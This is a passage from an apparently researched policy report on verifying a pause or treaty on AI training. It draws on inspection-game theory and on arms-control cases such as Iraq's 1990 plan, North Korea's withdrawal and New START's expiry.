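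MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a more extreme division, in which training is spread across small groups of chips. MIRI's draft treaty required any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be registered. It also prohibited unregistered groups from training together, but an inspector who found one small group would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a network. MIRI now proposes limiting a group's memory as well, to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. It calculates that this would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many groups.

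The network would then consist of tens of thousands of groups, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. This is plausible because small risks add up. If each of 20,000 groups had just a 1-in-10,000 chance of exposure, and the chances were independent, investigators would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. Inspecting that group might turn up evidence of the others.

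The same calculation is less reassuring for 20 medium-sized sites. Even if each had a 1% chance of exposure, investigators would find at least one only 18% of the time. MIRI's cost estimates also come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. MIRI's confidence depends partly on governments locating nearly all existing chips when the agreement begins, and current estimates of who owns them are far from that complete.

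### Limits on research

Efficiency gains come largely from research, so states might restrict that too. If a ban slowed the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the number of H100-equivalents needed would take more than 12 years to fall from 100,000 to 10,000, instead of two. But research is harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

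However, developers report that many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different model sizes. A secret laboratory can come up with ideas on a few chips, but it will need more chips to find out which ideas are worth using.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with a ban on research. Eight concern covert projects, 12 declared organisations such as AI companies, and five the use of known chips, while three are meant to stop dangerous models or methods from spreading. He acknowledges that five of the 28, including teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

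For declared organisations, he favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Governments could also place full-time auditors in the most important companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at power plants since 1978.

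Reviewing the code run on known chips could also expose a secret laboratory. If the laboratory developed a better training method but needed a large monitored cluster to use it, inspectors might notice that nobody had published the method. A state with a large enough hidden cluster could avoid this check.

Criminal penalties might deter many researchers. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview the most important ones. But a state running its own secret programme would protect its researchers from prosecution.

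### Signs before and after success

Some evidence can reach other governments in time for them to stop a project, but some doesn't exist until part of the work has succeeded.

| Sign | When it can first appear | What may delay or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from production or sales records | Before the site opens | Slow trade data; chips set aside before the agreement |
| Construction | Usually months before training | A site finished before the agreement |
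| A report from an insider or informant | At any stage | A small, loyal team |
| Heat and power use | When the chips start running | A small site, or one that resembles a factory |
| An unknown method in monitored training | After the secret research succeeds | The state uses only hidden chips |
| An unexplained gain in a model's abilities | After training | The state keeps the model from outside testers |

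Testing models for unexplained gains is the least useful of these methods against a surprise violation. Scher points out that testers need access to the model, so the method cannot work while development is entirely secret. Even with access, a high score would justify only further investigation, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how much a given amount of compute, data and research should improve a model.

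If a state had set chips aside and finished its site before the agreement, the stages when records and construction reveal the most would already be over. Until its model was ready, other governments would have to rely on heat, power use and information from people. In the six-month example, with one month for assessment and one for response, they would need solid evidence less than four months after training began.

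## How the timing of inspections affects the chance of detection

Whether evidence of a violation arrives in time depends partly on when inspectors look, and a state that plans to cheat will choose its start date around the inspection schedule. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest between state and inspectors. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) credit what was probably the first published inspection game to Melvin Dresher of the American research institute RAND, who proposed it in 1962 for problems such as verifying a nuclear test ban.

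### A fixed number of inspections

Dresher's game divides an agreement's life into n periods, such as months. The inspector has m inspections, fewer than n, and can make at most one per period. The state can violate the agreement once, in any period, or not at all. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period, but a violation in a period without an inspection is never detected. The state scores +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for complying throughout. The inspector's score is the negative of the state's. The state can count the inspections as they happen, so it always knows how many are left.

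The simplest case has two periods and one inspection. In the first period the two sides choose at the same time, and the state's score is as follows:

| | State complies for now | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | +1 | −1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | +1 |

If the inspector visits while the state is complying, the state scores +1 because it can cheat safely in the second period. If the inspector waits and the state complies, the inspector still has a visit for the second period, so the state does best to keep complying and scores 0.

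Let p be the probability that the inspector visits in the first period. A state that violates immediately scores 1 − 2p on average, and a state that waits scores p. The inspector does best by making these equal, so p is 1/3 and the state's average score is also 1/3. This average, called the value of the game, is not the probability that the state escapes detection. If both sides play as well as they can, the state will on average escape in four of every nine games, be caught in one and comply in four.

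Longer games can be solved by working backwards. With three periods and one inspection, the left-hand column contains 1 (the visit is gone) and 1/3 (the two-period game remains). Balancing the columns again gives p = 1/4 and a value of 1/2. Continuing in this way leads to a general formula:

**value to the state = C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]**

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a more general version that allows penalties of any size. It uses b for the penalty as a multiple of the reward for a successful violation, and multiplies each term C(n, i) in the brackets by b to the power m − i. Dresher's payoffs correspond to b = 1, which makes all those multipliers 1 and gives the formula above. For 12 monthly periods, the values are:

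| Inspections a year | No penalty (b = 0) | Penalty equal to the reward (b = 1) | Penalty ten times the reward (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.18 | Below 0.001 |

With Dresher's payoffs, a state facing one inspection a year can still expect most of what it would gain with no inspections. More inspections reduce that gain substantially. In the 1963 test-ban talks, for example, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. If there had been 12 suspicious tremors a year and each counted as one period, going from three inspections to seven would have cut the value of a single secret test from 0.55 to 0.10.

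Under a fixed quota, however, the state can wait until the inspector has used up the inspections. Von Stengel examines a version in which a detected violation hurts the inspector too, since it means that the agreement has failed. The inspector publicly commits to a probability of visiting in each period and uses a device such as a roulette wheel to decide whether to visit. The state's best response is to comply while any inspections remain and cheat once they are gone. If the year's only inspection falls in March, the state has nine months without an inspection. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomising device, so that inspections would never run out.

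The model can also cover violations that take several steps. Suppose a state needs six separate months of secret work and gains nothing until it has finished the last one. With three inspections a year and b = 1, the value falls from 0.55 to 0.07, even though the only penalty in the model for being caught before the sixth month is the end of the attempt. The inspector can use the same schedule without knowing how many steps the state has completed. A state facing occasional inspections therefore gains a lot by doing as much as possible lawfully and leaving only a short forbidden step.

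### A visit that the state cannot see

In Dresher's game a violation lasts one period, but in a problem Diamond solved in 1982 it continues until somebody finds it, and the state wants it to last as long as possible. Forbidden software on a drone is an example of this second kind, since it may be useful to an air force every day it stays there.

The agreement runs from time 0 to time 1, a period that could be one year. A thorough inspection at time 1 finds any violation. Before that, the inspector makes one visit, which finds any violation already under way. The state does not notice this visit.

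If the inspector always comes at the midpoint of the year and the state knows this, the state can start a violation either at the beginning of the year or just after the visit, and continue it for half the year. Any other fixed date would leave more than half the year either before or after the visit.

The inspector can do better by choosing the date at random. Let q(s) be the probability density of the visit at time s, meaning the chance per unit of time that it happens then. Compare a state that starts at s with one that starts a very short time ds later. Starting later costs the state ds of undetected time. But with probability q(s) × ds the visit falls within that short delay and misses the violation, which then lasts until the end of the year, a gain of 1 − s. The inspector wants the state to have no preferred start date, so the loss must equal the gain:

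**q(s) × (1 − s) = 1, so q(s) = 1 ÷ (1 − s)**

With this density, the probability that the visit has taken place by time t is −ln(1 − t). It reaches 1 when t = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63 (e is the mathematical constant 2.718…), so the inspector never comes later than that. A state that starts a violation at that time goes undetected for the rest of the year, which is 1/e of the year, or about 37%. Every earlier start gives the same average undetected time, so the state cannot expect to go undetected for more than about 37% of the year.

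Over a year, this is an average of 4.4 months, instead of the six that a fixed midpoint visit allows, and the last possible visit is around 19 August. To choose the date, the inspector can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and visit when a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year has passed. But if the visit falls in early January and the state starts its violation a day later, the violation lasts almost the whole year.

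Avenhaus and Krieger present Diamond's solution for any number of visits. Applied to a year, it gives these delays:

| Visits before the final inspection | Longest delay with evenly spaced, known dates | Average delay with the best random, unseen dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.8 months |

All of these figures assume that a visit never misses a violation and never raises a false alarm. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, drop both assumptions for the case of one visit. Let β be the probability that the visit misses a violation and α the probability that it raises a false alarm when there is none. The state's average undetected time, as a fraction of the year, is then:

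**[α + (1 − β) × (1 − α)^((1 − β + α) ÷ α)] ÷ (1 − β + α)**

As both errors approach zero, this becomes Diamond's 1/e. If the visit misses 20% of violations and never raises a false alarm, the average delay grows from 4.4 to 5.4 months. Adding a 10% chance of a false alarm increases it to 5.5 months. False alarms help the state because they reveal that the visit has happened. The state can then start cheating immediately, knowing that nobody will look again before the final inspection. This calculation leaves out the political cost of accusing an innocent state.

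### When the state sees the inspectors arrive

Foreign inspectors who walk into a data centre are hard to overlook. If the state can wait for them to leave and then decide whether to start, Avenhaus and Krieger find that the inspector gains nothing from random dates. With m visits before the final inspection, the best schedule spaces them evenly, and the state's average undetected time is:

**1 ÷ [1 + m × (1 − β)]**

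If three visits never miss a violation, the delay before detection is three months, the same as for the fixed dates in the table above. Knowing the whole schedule in advance does not help the state extend this delay. If each of the three visits misses 20% of violations, the average delay rises to 3.5 months. The inspectors should then visit slightly earlier, every 2.8 months, leaving a longer gap before the final inspection, which never misses.

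The formula depends only on the number of visits multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, so inspectors can check less on each visit if they visit more often. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which a facility has 100 sealed items, the state must tamper with three of them, and the average delay must not exceed 2.9 months. Inspectors can meet this target with four visits that check 40 items each or seven that check 18 each. The seven visits require fewer checks overall, 126 instead of 160, but more travel. Inspectors checking random samples of chips would face the same choice.

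Random timing is most useful for checks that the operator cannot observe. For instance, analysts could keep secret when they examine stored power readings or network samples. Inspectors who try to arrive unnoticed may still fail. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

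### Fixed and random visits compared

The games above measure a state's average gain. Designing an agreement on AI training also requires estimating how likely a breakout of a given length is to go undetected by inspectors. Suppose inspectors make four visits a year, and each visit has a 0.8 probability of detecting a violation in progress.

If inspections come every three months on known dates, a state can start a two-month breakout the day after one and finish a month before the next, with no risk of detection. It cannot plan around inspections that come at random times. These are usually modeled with a memoryless schedule, in which the chance of an inspection on any day is the same however recently the last one took place. The gaps between inspections then follow an exponential distribution. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) tests inspection plans against this distribution and rejects any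 plan whose gaps differ too much from it.

With random visits, the chance of escape is:

**e^(−λ × (1 − β) × T)**

Here λ is the average number of visits a year, β is again the chance that a visit misses the violation, and T is the length of the breakout in years. With λ = 4 and β = 0.2, an average of 3.2 visits a year would expose a violation. For a two-month breakout, T is 1/6 and the chance of escape is e^(−0.53), or 0.59.

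| Length of breakout | Chance of escape, fixed quarterly visits and the best start date | Chance of escape, random visits averaging four a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Two months | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Four months | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Just under six months | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Just under nine months | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Random visits work better than fixed ones only against breakouts short enough to fit between two fixed visits. A four-month breakout cannot avoid a quarterly visit, but it could fall entirely between two random visits. If random visits average four a year, there is a 14% chance that no inspector comes in a given six months.

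Detection also has to leave time for a response, so in the earlier six-month example evidence must arrive within the first four months. Random visits fail to produce it by then 34% of the time, and quarterly visits 20% of the time. Random visits would expose a two-month breakout in 41% of cases, but always too late for other governments to stop it. The prospect of discovery might still discourage the state from trying.

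Even random visits at this rate would have little chance of detecting a two-week breakout. Inspectors would need about 52 visits a year for an 80% chance of finding it. At most sites, that would mean stationing inspectors permanently or using an instrument such as the power meter described earlier.

The calculation treats each visit as an independent chance of finding the violation. But a method of concealment that fools the inspectors in March will probably fool them again in June. Under either schedule, a nine-month breakout would then be more likely to escape detection than the table indicates.

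### Detection before a deadline

Avenhaus and Krieger call models such as Diamond's "playing for time", because the state benefits from each extra day the violation goes undetected. In their other main class, critical-time models, the inspector succeeds only by finding the violation within a set period. This idea comes from the IAEA's estimates of how long it takes to make a weapon. Critical-time models also suit AI training, because a half-trained model may be of little use.

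*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, was the first study to use a critical time in models of whether inspections deter a violation. It divides the year into periods as long as the critical time. The inspector and the state both plan in advance. An inspection counts as timely if it takes place at the end of the period in which the state cheats.

If there are no false alarms and the critical time is one month, the inspector should give every month the same probability of inspection. With four inspections a year, that probability is 1/3, because the probabilities for the 12 months must add up to four. If the inspector gives one month a higher probability, another must have a lower one, and the state will choose that month for its violation. If each inspection finds a violation 80% of the time, the chance of timely detection is 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27%.

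With a critical time of two months, the year has only six periods and the chance of detection is 53%. Whenever the critical time halves, inspectors must double their visits to keep the same chance. In Gan's scenario, the time needed to catch up falls by more than half during two years of a pause, so an inspection rate written into the agreement at the start would give less protection every year.

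If inspections can produce false alarms, a state that waits to cheat risks being accused before it has done anything, which makes it more likely to cheat early. The inspector's best response is to shift a little of the probability of inspection to earlier periods.

### When predictable inspections are better

Economists have studied a similar problem in which an employer pays for inspections and wants the cheapest schedule that keeps an employee from shirking. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employee who runs a project and can secretly shirk. Working makes a public success more likely, shirking makes a public failure more likely, and either outcome ends the project. If an inspection uncovers past shirking, the employer closes the project.

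Ball and Knoepfle first suppose that inspections are perfect. If work mainly brings success sooner, as when an entrepreneur develops a new product, evenly spaced inspections are cheapest for the employer. If work mainly prevents failure, as when a bank manages its risks, the employer should inspect at random, with a constant probability per unit of time. Choosing the wrong kind of schedule can multiply the cost of inspections by any amount, depending on the circumstances.

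An inspection deters shirking only if the project is likely to still be running when the inspector arrives. A reckless banker may expect his bank to collapse within months, so an inspection in two years hardly worries him, but one tomorrow does. If inspections are random, one could always come tomorrow. An entrepreneur who shirks, by contrast, makes success less likely and prolongs the project. She can expect to still be working on it when a distant inspection comes, so deterring her does not require the chance of an early one.

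A state attempting a short breakout is closer to the banker. It expects to finish soon, so an inspection due after that has little influence on its decision. This favours random visits, as the table above does. But the comparison is loose, because Ball and Knoepfle's banker gets nothing further once the bank fails, while the state's largest gains begin once its breakout succeeds.

They also consider imperfect inspections, which can miss past shirking. If somebody has just passed an inspection, a second one soon afterwards will probably give the same result and waste money. Where work mainly prevents failure and inspections are fairly accurate, the best schedule combines fixed and random timing. No inspections take place for a fixed period after each one. The next may come as soon as that period ends, and otherwise it comes at a random time. If inspections are inaccurate enough, evenly spaced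 ones are best, even for the bank.

The fixed quiet period would be dangerous in arms control. An employer can tolerate it because evidence of shirking never disappears in the main model, so the next visit may still uncover that evidence. A state could complete a two-week breakout during the quiet period, and finding the evidence a month later would not undo the breakout.

### Gains, evidence and penalties

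All these schedules depend on payoffs that the theorist writes down at the start. In the simplest case, Avenhaus finds that a state will comply if its chance of detection is greater than:

**1 ÷ (1 + b)**

If the penalty equals the gain, inspectors need a detection probability above 50% to deter a violation, and if the gain is nine times the penalty, they need more than 90%. Random visits averaging four a year would deter a two-month breakout only if the penalty were more than 1.4 times the gain. For a two-week breakout, the penalty would have to be nearly eight times the gain.

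A large enough penalty can make precise timing unnecessary. Avenhaus describes a model he developed with Canty, in which the state sees one visit during the year and faces a certain final inspection. Suppose the visit misses 20% of violations, there are no false alarms, and the penalty equals 60% of what the state would gain from a full year of undetected cheating. Any announced date between late May and the beginning of July would then deter the state. If the penalty were below 56% of that gain, no date would deter it. If the state could not see the visit, a well-chosen random schedule would deter it with a penalty as low as 45% of that gain.

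For ticket inspections, the fare and the fine are both public. Avenhaus calculates that inspectors should check a fraction of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, so with a €3 fare and a €60 fine they would check one passenger in 20. Munich's actual figures were close to this rule. Nobody has comparable figures for a secretly trained military model. A government that expects the model to decide a war will value it far more than one that expects a slightly better drone, and inspectors cannot know which expectation is right.

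Some officials object that these models treat every state as a possible cheat, even after it has ratified the treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without calculating what the state would gain by cheating. The inspector's incentives must be considered too. If visits sometimes cause damaging false alarms and the inspector is confident that the state is complying, he has a reason to stop visiting, and the state then has a reason to cheat. A binding commitment to keep inspecting removes this temptation.

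The models also assume that inspectors recognise a violation when they find one. Rothenstein and Zamir allow for inspectors' mistakes, but assume that after an alarm both sides can tell whether it was justified. At a data centre, the alarm may be that the declared work does not explain a quarter of the chip-hours used, and the two governments may never agree on what that means. In Diamond's model, inspectors find any violation that began before their visit, but an air force that reinstalls the approved software before they arrive may leave nothing for them to find. Dresher's game describes that case better, because an inspection succeeds only if it takes place in the same period as the violation.

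Most practical experience with this kind of analysis comes from nuclear safeguards. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that planners have used it much less for other treaties, so there is little evidence of how well its assumptions would hold for AI.

The assumption about punishment is the most doubtful one when a state breaks out to gain a decisive capability. In Dresher's game, detection ends the attempt and the penalty follows automatically, but in reality other governments would have to impose the penalty on a state that might already have its new weapon. If they could not, b would be zero, and with six inspections a year the value of cheating would rise from 0.18 to 0.50. Even that figure assumes that detection stops the violation.

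## Arms-control violations timed to avoid inspectors

Governments that violated arms-control agreements have seldom had to wait until no inspection was due, as inspection games assume they would. They mostly broke the rules at places inspectors never visited, left an agreement openly, or had signed one that provided for no inspections. Iraq's 1990 plan is the clearest example of one built around the date of an inspection.

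*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the fullest comparison of nuclear arms control with AI. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. But in about 50 years of the treaty's standard inspections, Baker finds no state that tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from an inspected facility, though Iraq's plan came close to being an exception. The public record leaves out violations that nobody found, so it is not proof that timed cheating is rare.

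### How nuclear inspectors set their calendar

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The frequency of inspections then depends on the detection goals given earlier, which reflect how quickly a state could make each material into weapon components. According to Baker, inspections typically take place every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

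Suppose a research reactor stores fresh, highly enriched fuel containing 30 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than a significant quantity, and a state could convert it in one to three weeks, so the one-month detection goal applies. Once the fuel has been irradiated in the reactor, conversion takes one to three months, and the detection goal lengthens to three months.

These intervals are meant to catch an abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity all at once. If the state removes material gradually, inspectors look for the loss by comparing the facility's accounts with its stock over a longer period.

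A state that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. For example, it can borrow nuclear material from another facility to replace missing material until the inspectors leave, a method listed in the IAEA's safeguards glossary. Inspectors can defeat this by visiting both facilities at the same time. The IAEA also makes some visits at random times, with at least 24 hours' notice, and Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Its yearly plan for each state is an internal document that it can change at any time.

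Critics cited by Baker think the significant quantities are two to eight times too high, and that modern enrichment plants work much faster than the goals assume. A state that needed only a quarter of a significant quantity could take that much without the loss counting as serious under the agency's definition.

The agency no longer applies the same schedule everywhere. Cochran notes that it may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. That finding normally requires an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with such agreements. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the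 material they had declared.

### The Soviet return to testing in 1961

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. No treaty required them to stop, and no inspectors checked whether they had. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless a Western power did, and France exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

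The moratorium covered only explosions, so Soviet laboratories could keep designing warheads and crews could prepare the test sites. In July 1961, with negotiations still going on and a crisis over Berlin at its height, Nikita Khrushchev told his senior weapons scientists that testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected without success.

On 30 August, Moscow announced its decision to resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first explosion on 1 September. More than 50 others followed by early November, including a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. Other governments detected the explosions easily because most took place in the atmosphere, but they had no comparable way to detect the decision or the laboratory work.

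The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, 236 days after the Soviet Union had. In the meantime, only the Soviet Union could test large weapons in the air. Better detection would have done little to shorten that period. The American government needed weapons, ships and crews ready to test, and it could have kept them ready without breaking the moratorium.

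This case is the best historical match for a state that lawfully assembles chips, data and staff and then quickly breaks the limits on military AI, although the case itself was not legally a violation.

### Iraq's plan for the months after a visit

Iraq was a party to the NPT and kept highly enriched uranium as fuel for its research reactors, under IAEA inspection. It invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that in mid-August Iraqi leaders ordered scientists to extract the uranium from the fuel, enrich part of it further and build a bomb within six months.

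*How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, published by the Middle East Policy Council, reports that Iraq later told UN inspectors it had planned to wait until the IAEA made its routine visit in November 1990 and found the fuel in place. Iraq would then divert all the uranium and aim to have a weapon by April 1991. This timing depends on what Iraqi officials admitted afterwards, but the April target matches the one American and UN officials disclosed in 1995.

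The Iraqis knew the inspectors' habits well. One Iraqi physicist had been an inspector for the agency. Staff at the Tuwaitha research centre spent days before inspections rehearsing answers to likely questions, then led the inspectors along routes that avoided the buildings used for secret work.

Foreign governments knew that the fuel existed and that Iraq might use it. American intelligence estimated that Iraq could build a device in six months to a year if it had enough highly enriched uranium. But foreign governments did not know that Iraq had given the order. The air campaign that began on 17 January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait also stopped the bomb project.

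By then the project was several months late. Albright judges that Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before the summer or the end of 1991, and a warhead small enough for its missiles would have taken much longer. Any thorough inspection in the spring would therefore have found the fuel missing before the bomb was ready, if Iraq had let the inspectors in. A plan that fits between two visits on paper can easily overrun, which gives inspectors extra time to detect the violation that the games in the previous section do not include.

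After the war, IAEA inspectors quickly found most of the declared material. Iraqi staff showed them pits in farmland where workers had buried irradiated uranium during the bombing. According to an account in the IAEA Bulletin (1992), "the initial omens looked good". Nearly all of the stock was still there, and nothing about it revealed the plan to take it.

Outsiders learned of the plan only five years after the order, once Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, had defected in August 1995. Iraq then handed over documents it had hidden for four years, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq’s Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (1995). The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the disclosures did not substantially change the agency's view that the programme was under control. American officials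 replied that the agency had given Iraq a clean bill of health a year earlier.

The crash plan was only a small part of Iraq's nuclear effort. For most of the 1980s, Iraq had worked on enriching its own uranium, successfully hiding the work in buildings that inspectors did not enter, some of them next to declared facilities. It turned to the inspected fuel and the gaps between inspections when war was close and the secret plants were still years from producing enough.

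Iraq also tried to gain hours by stalling inspectors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, guards kept the second post-war inspection team waiting at the front gate of a military camp while a convoy carrying enrichment equipment left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy as Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

### North Korea's withdrawal

The NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea accepted the treaty's inspections in 1992, and inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

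Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors monitoring the roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods there could see that nobody was using them, but the rods stayed in the country and contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

That agreement broke down late in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of having a secret uranium-enrichment programme. In December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, saying it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Baker calls the procedure questionable, and the parties have never settled whether it was valid.

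Evidence came almost immediately, because North Korea disabled the IAEA's cameras, made its inspectors leave, and announced its intentions. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no penalty until 2006. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

North Korea's violation was detected almost immediately, but the response did not arrive in time. North Korea chose a moment when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. The timing may have helped it, but historians cannot tell how much, because neighbours within range of its artillery would have had reason to avoid a confrontation in any year.

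### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments responsible for administering it. The treaty bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it gives no international body a right to inspect, so a violator had no inspection schedule to plan around.

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme around the time the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

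Outsiders got their first strong clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Without inspections to test that claim, American scientists argued about it for more than a decade.

Solid evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues cite the case in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) as evidence of what can happen when a treaty relies on states' own reports. Detection took more than 14 years, several times longer than a state could have delayed it by timing a violation around regular inspections.

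### New START's known end date

Monitoring can also end lawfully, when a treaty expires. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. In 2021 the two governments extended it until 5 February 2026. Each therefore knew five years ahead when it could deploy more warheads without breaking a limit or showing them to the other's inspectors.

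Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia formally halted them in August 2022, then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues report that both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits. By the time the treaty expired, neither side had inspected the other's bases for nearly six years.

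Tefera and colleagues observe that the expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades. Each government can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but it can no longer send inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carries. A state can raise that number without building new missiles.

An earlier treaty, START I, let either side disperse its missiles and bombers in a crisis to protect them, and suspend nearly all the verification rules while it did so. According to Baker, the parties expected to use this right only rarely, but refused to restrict how often or for how long they could use it. They valued the survival of their forces above continuous inspection, and armed forces that depend on AI may well ask for a similar exemption.

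### What the treaty data show

The cases above are a handful of dramatic ones, but a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear-disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, covers many more agreements. In April 2026 about 60 researchers and students spent two days analysing it for lessons on AI. Tefera and colleagues' study of 128 agreements, described earlier, came from this event. Three other teams looked more closely at agreements with verification.

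*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how strong their verification is. The score combines six features, including the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections begin automatically. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions.

| Agreement | Verification score | What became of it |
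|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in 2026 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.74 | Collapsed in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force |

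Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. Strong verification did not keep the agreements alive (see the table's last column), perhaps because most of them depended on two or three governments, any of which could end the agreement.

The scores are also of little use for judging timing, because none of the six features measures how often inspectors come or how quickly they would find a violation. New START kept its high score while no inspections were taking place, because the score is based on the treaty's text. The team chose the weights itself, and different weights would change the ranking.

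Two teams studied who carries out inspections, using the same 99 verification mechanisms. One team says these come from 31 agreements and the other says 33, and neither explains the difference. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. In agreements with more parties, they do so in 53% of the mechanisms, and international bodies carry out the inspections in the rest.

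International bodies also handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for investigating a suspected violation, although they handle only 21% of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small number, and a written right to investigate has little effect if nobody uses it. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) note that states have generally not demanded such inspections when a great power protects the suspect. This is one reason they want a future AI inspectorate to act on automatic triggers.

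Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that international inspectors use remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Cameras help against a violator who waits for inspectors to leave. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with a rival's satellites and other national technical means are in two-party treaties. An AI agreement among many states that copied only one of these approaches would lack either the cameras or the protection for satellites.

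### Which lessons apply to AI

The strongest lesson is that inspections of declared sites can miss secret ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones, and the agency's standard inspections missed them. The negotiators who designed those inspections around 1970 assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report hidden plants, and that most countries could not build them. An AI agreement that put all its instruments in declared data centres would rest on similar assumptions.

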